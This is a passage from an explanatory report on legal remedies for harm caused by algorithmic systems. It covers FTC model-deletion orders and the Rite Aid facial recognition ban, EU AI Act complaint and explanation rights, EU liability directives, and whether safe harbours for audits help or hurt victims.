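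Both countries have had to choose between speed and precision. A fixed payment is quick, but it gives the same amount to someone who spent a weekend on paperwork and someone who lost a home. Individual assessment can account for the difference but takes much longer. Governments could pay everyone a fixed amount early and then assess the worst cases individually, which is roughly what the Dutch scheme attempts. Its backlog shows that this still requires many skilled assessors.

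### Courts, regulators, ombudsmen and compensation schemes

Neither country lacked bodies to which people could complain. The difficulty was that each body could provide only some of the five remedies.

| Body | Can it stop or correct a system? | Can it reverse decisions or pay victims? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Often, through an order or a ruling on the law | Yes, if the law recognises the harm | Someone has to sue and obtain evidence, and a settlement can end the case without a ruling |
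| Regulator | Often, within its field | Sometimes | It may lack staff, expertise or political support |
| Ombudsman | Usually only by recommendation | Usually only by recommendation | It depends on honest answers and pressure from others |
| Compensation scheme | No | It pays victims, often without requiring proof of fault | It leaves the system unchanged, and the government has to set it up |

These bodies work best together. A regulator can uncover evidence that victims later use in court, and an ombudsman's report can persuade parliament to pay for a compensation scheme. New York's enforcement of its hiring law shows that even a regulator that can issue fines may achieve little if it waits for complaints.

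*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 American civil actions over algorithmic discrimination, including private lawsuits such as *Mobley v. Workday* and complaints to regulators. Many of them ended in settlements. In one, the Department of Justice accused Meta of discriminating in how it delivered housing adverts on Facebook. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum but a trivial sum for the company. Far more important, the settlement required Meta to stop using characteristics such as race and sex to target these adverts and to develop an alternative.

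The 15 cases can't be used to estimate how often victims succeed, because the researchers chose cases with detailed allegations. They do show that investigators often lack data on people's race or sex, as in New York's bias audits. Investigators also need better methods for finding an algorithm that is equally accurate but less discriminatory. Without such an alternative, a court may be able to rule against a system but have little idea what correction to order.

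### Model deletion and the Rite Aid ban

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as the data used to train them. Under a 2021 settlement with the FTC, the photo app Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures after misleading them about its use of the technology. A year later the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms it had built with data collected from children without their parents' permission, and to pay $1.5 million.

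Deleting a model stops the company from profiting from data it should not have used. It also means investigators don't have to work out how each photograph affected the model, which is nearly impossible. But deletion doesn't compensate anyone, and a company can often train a replacement on lawful data. The models in these cases were small. A court might hesitate to order the deletion of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars if only a small share of its training data was unlawful.

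In 2023 the FTC went further and banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores to identify suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, it produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or expelled innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl whom they searched. Chien and colleagues note that the FTC alleged false matches were especially likely for women and for Black, Latino and Asian customers. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to the ban.

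The settlement banned the system and required Rite Aid to delete the images and any models built with them. If the company used such a system again, it would have to tell customers when it added them to its database and investigate their complaints. People whom staff had wrongly accused received no money from the settlement. Rite Aid had already stopped using the technology in 2020, so the ban would mainly have prevented it from starting again, but the company closed its last stores in 2025.

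Since 2025 the FTC has focused more on companies that make false claims about their AI products, and on chatbots' effects on children. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose software could generate fake customer reviews, after President Trump had told it in his AI plan to reconsider orders that unduly burdened innovation. The new approach could still help people whom a company has deceived, but it makes another case like Rite Aid's less likely, because that case relied mainly on the harm the system caused, not on a false claim about it.

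### Complaints and explanations in the EU

Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who has reason to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. But the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to compensation or to a particular outcome. EU data protection law is stronger because it lets people go to court if a data protection authority fails to deal with their complaint.

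Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them, such as refusing them a job or a loan. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Both articles apply from August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the EU has postponed most rules on high-risk systems until December 2027, so applicants may struggle to rely on Article 86 before then.

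People who want an explanation sooner may have a better chance under data protection law, because of a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used personal data to produce the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it could be useful to explain how different data would have changed the result.

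Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court said a company can't refuse an explanation on this ground alone. The company must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A rejected borrower could then learn, for example, that an old address had lowered their score, and ask the lender to correct the address.

This right is limited to solely automated decisions, although the court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as one if the lender relies on it heavily. A company may fall outside the rule if it can show that an employee genuinely considered each case. Article 86 of the AI Act will also cover decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output.

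### Who pays under EU liability law?

An explanation may show that a company acted wrongly, but it doesn't compensate the person harmed. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

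A new Product Liability Directive will partly fill the gap. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a company refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely to exist.

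The directive could help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. A job applicant rejected by biased software would therefore get nothing under it, nor would most people charged with a false debt. The AI Liability Directive would have covered a wider range of harms, provided national law allowed compensation for them. People with these claims still have to rely on ordinary national law, and the company they are suing often holds the evidence.

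### Does liability discourage honest audits?

Companies argue that strong liability makes them less willing to look for faults, because an honest audit can become evidence against them. An invented example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a vendor's software may have caused $10 million of harm. Without an audit, the victims have a 10% chance of winning in court, so the vendor's expected cost is $1 million. If the victims could obtain an audit report that identified the fault, their chance would rise to 50% and the vendor's expected cost to $5 million. A manager who cared only about money might therefore prefer not to commission the audit.

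A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. If a law kept the audit report out of court, the vendor could commission it and repair the software for future customers without adding to its expected losses. Past victims would be no worse off than if the vendor had never commissioned the audit, but they would lose evidence that could have helped them.

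This argument works only if the audit is voluntary. When a law already requires the audit, a safe harbour takes evidence away from victims without leading to more testing. A better response would be to penalise failure to test, for instance by letting courts treat it as negligence. No-fault liability also weakens the argument, because a manufacturer is liable whether or not it knew of the defect. An audit report might still help a victim prove that the defect existed.

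American lending law has a narrow version of this protection. A lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination, for example by sending people to pose as borrowers, can keep the results confidential only if it corrects any likely violation. The protection doesn't cover its ordinary loan files. Since January 2026, Texas has also given AI companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own testing and follow a recognised risk management framework. The Texas rule gives companies more reason to test, but because it is wider, it could also protect a company that has good procedures and a harmful product.

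To protect outside researchers, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue them or close their accounts for testing systems in good faith. This would encourage audits without protecting companies from claims by people their systems had harmed. Companies would need to exclude from the promise anyone who used research as a cover for attacks.

There is little direct evidence of how many audits are never done because of fear of liability. New York's auditors described employers that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, which suggests that legal risk discourages employers from publishing results at least as much as it discourages them from testing. Robodebt officials hid adverse legal advice mainly to protect a policy that was supposed to save money, so protection from lawsuits would probably not have made them more honest.

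The most defensible safe harbour would reduce a company's penalties but not what it owes its victims. A company that found a fault, reported it promptly and repaired it could avoid a fine, but it would still have to identify the people affected, reverse the faulty decisions and pay compensation. Companies would have less incentive to test than under complete immunity, because compensation may cost far more than the fine. But complete immunity would leave victims to bear their own losses.
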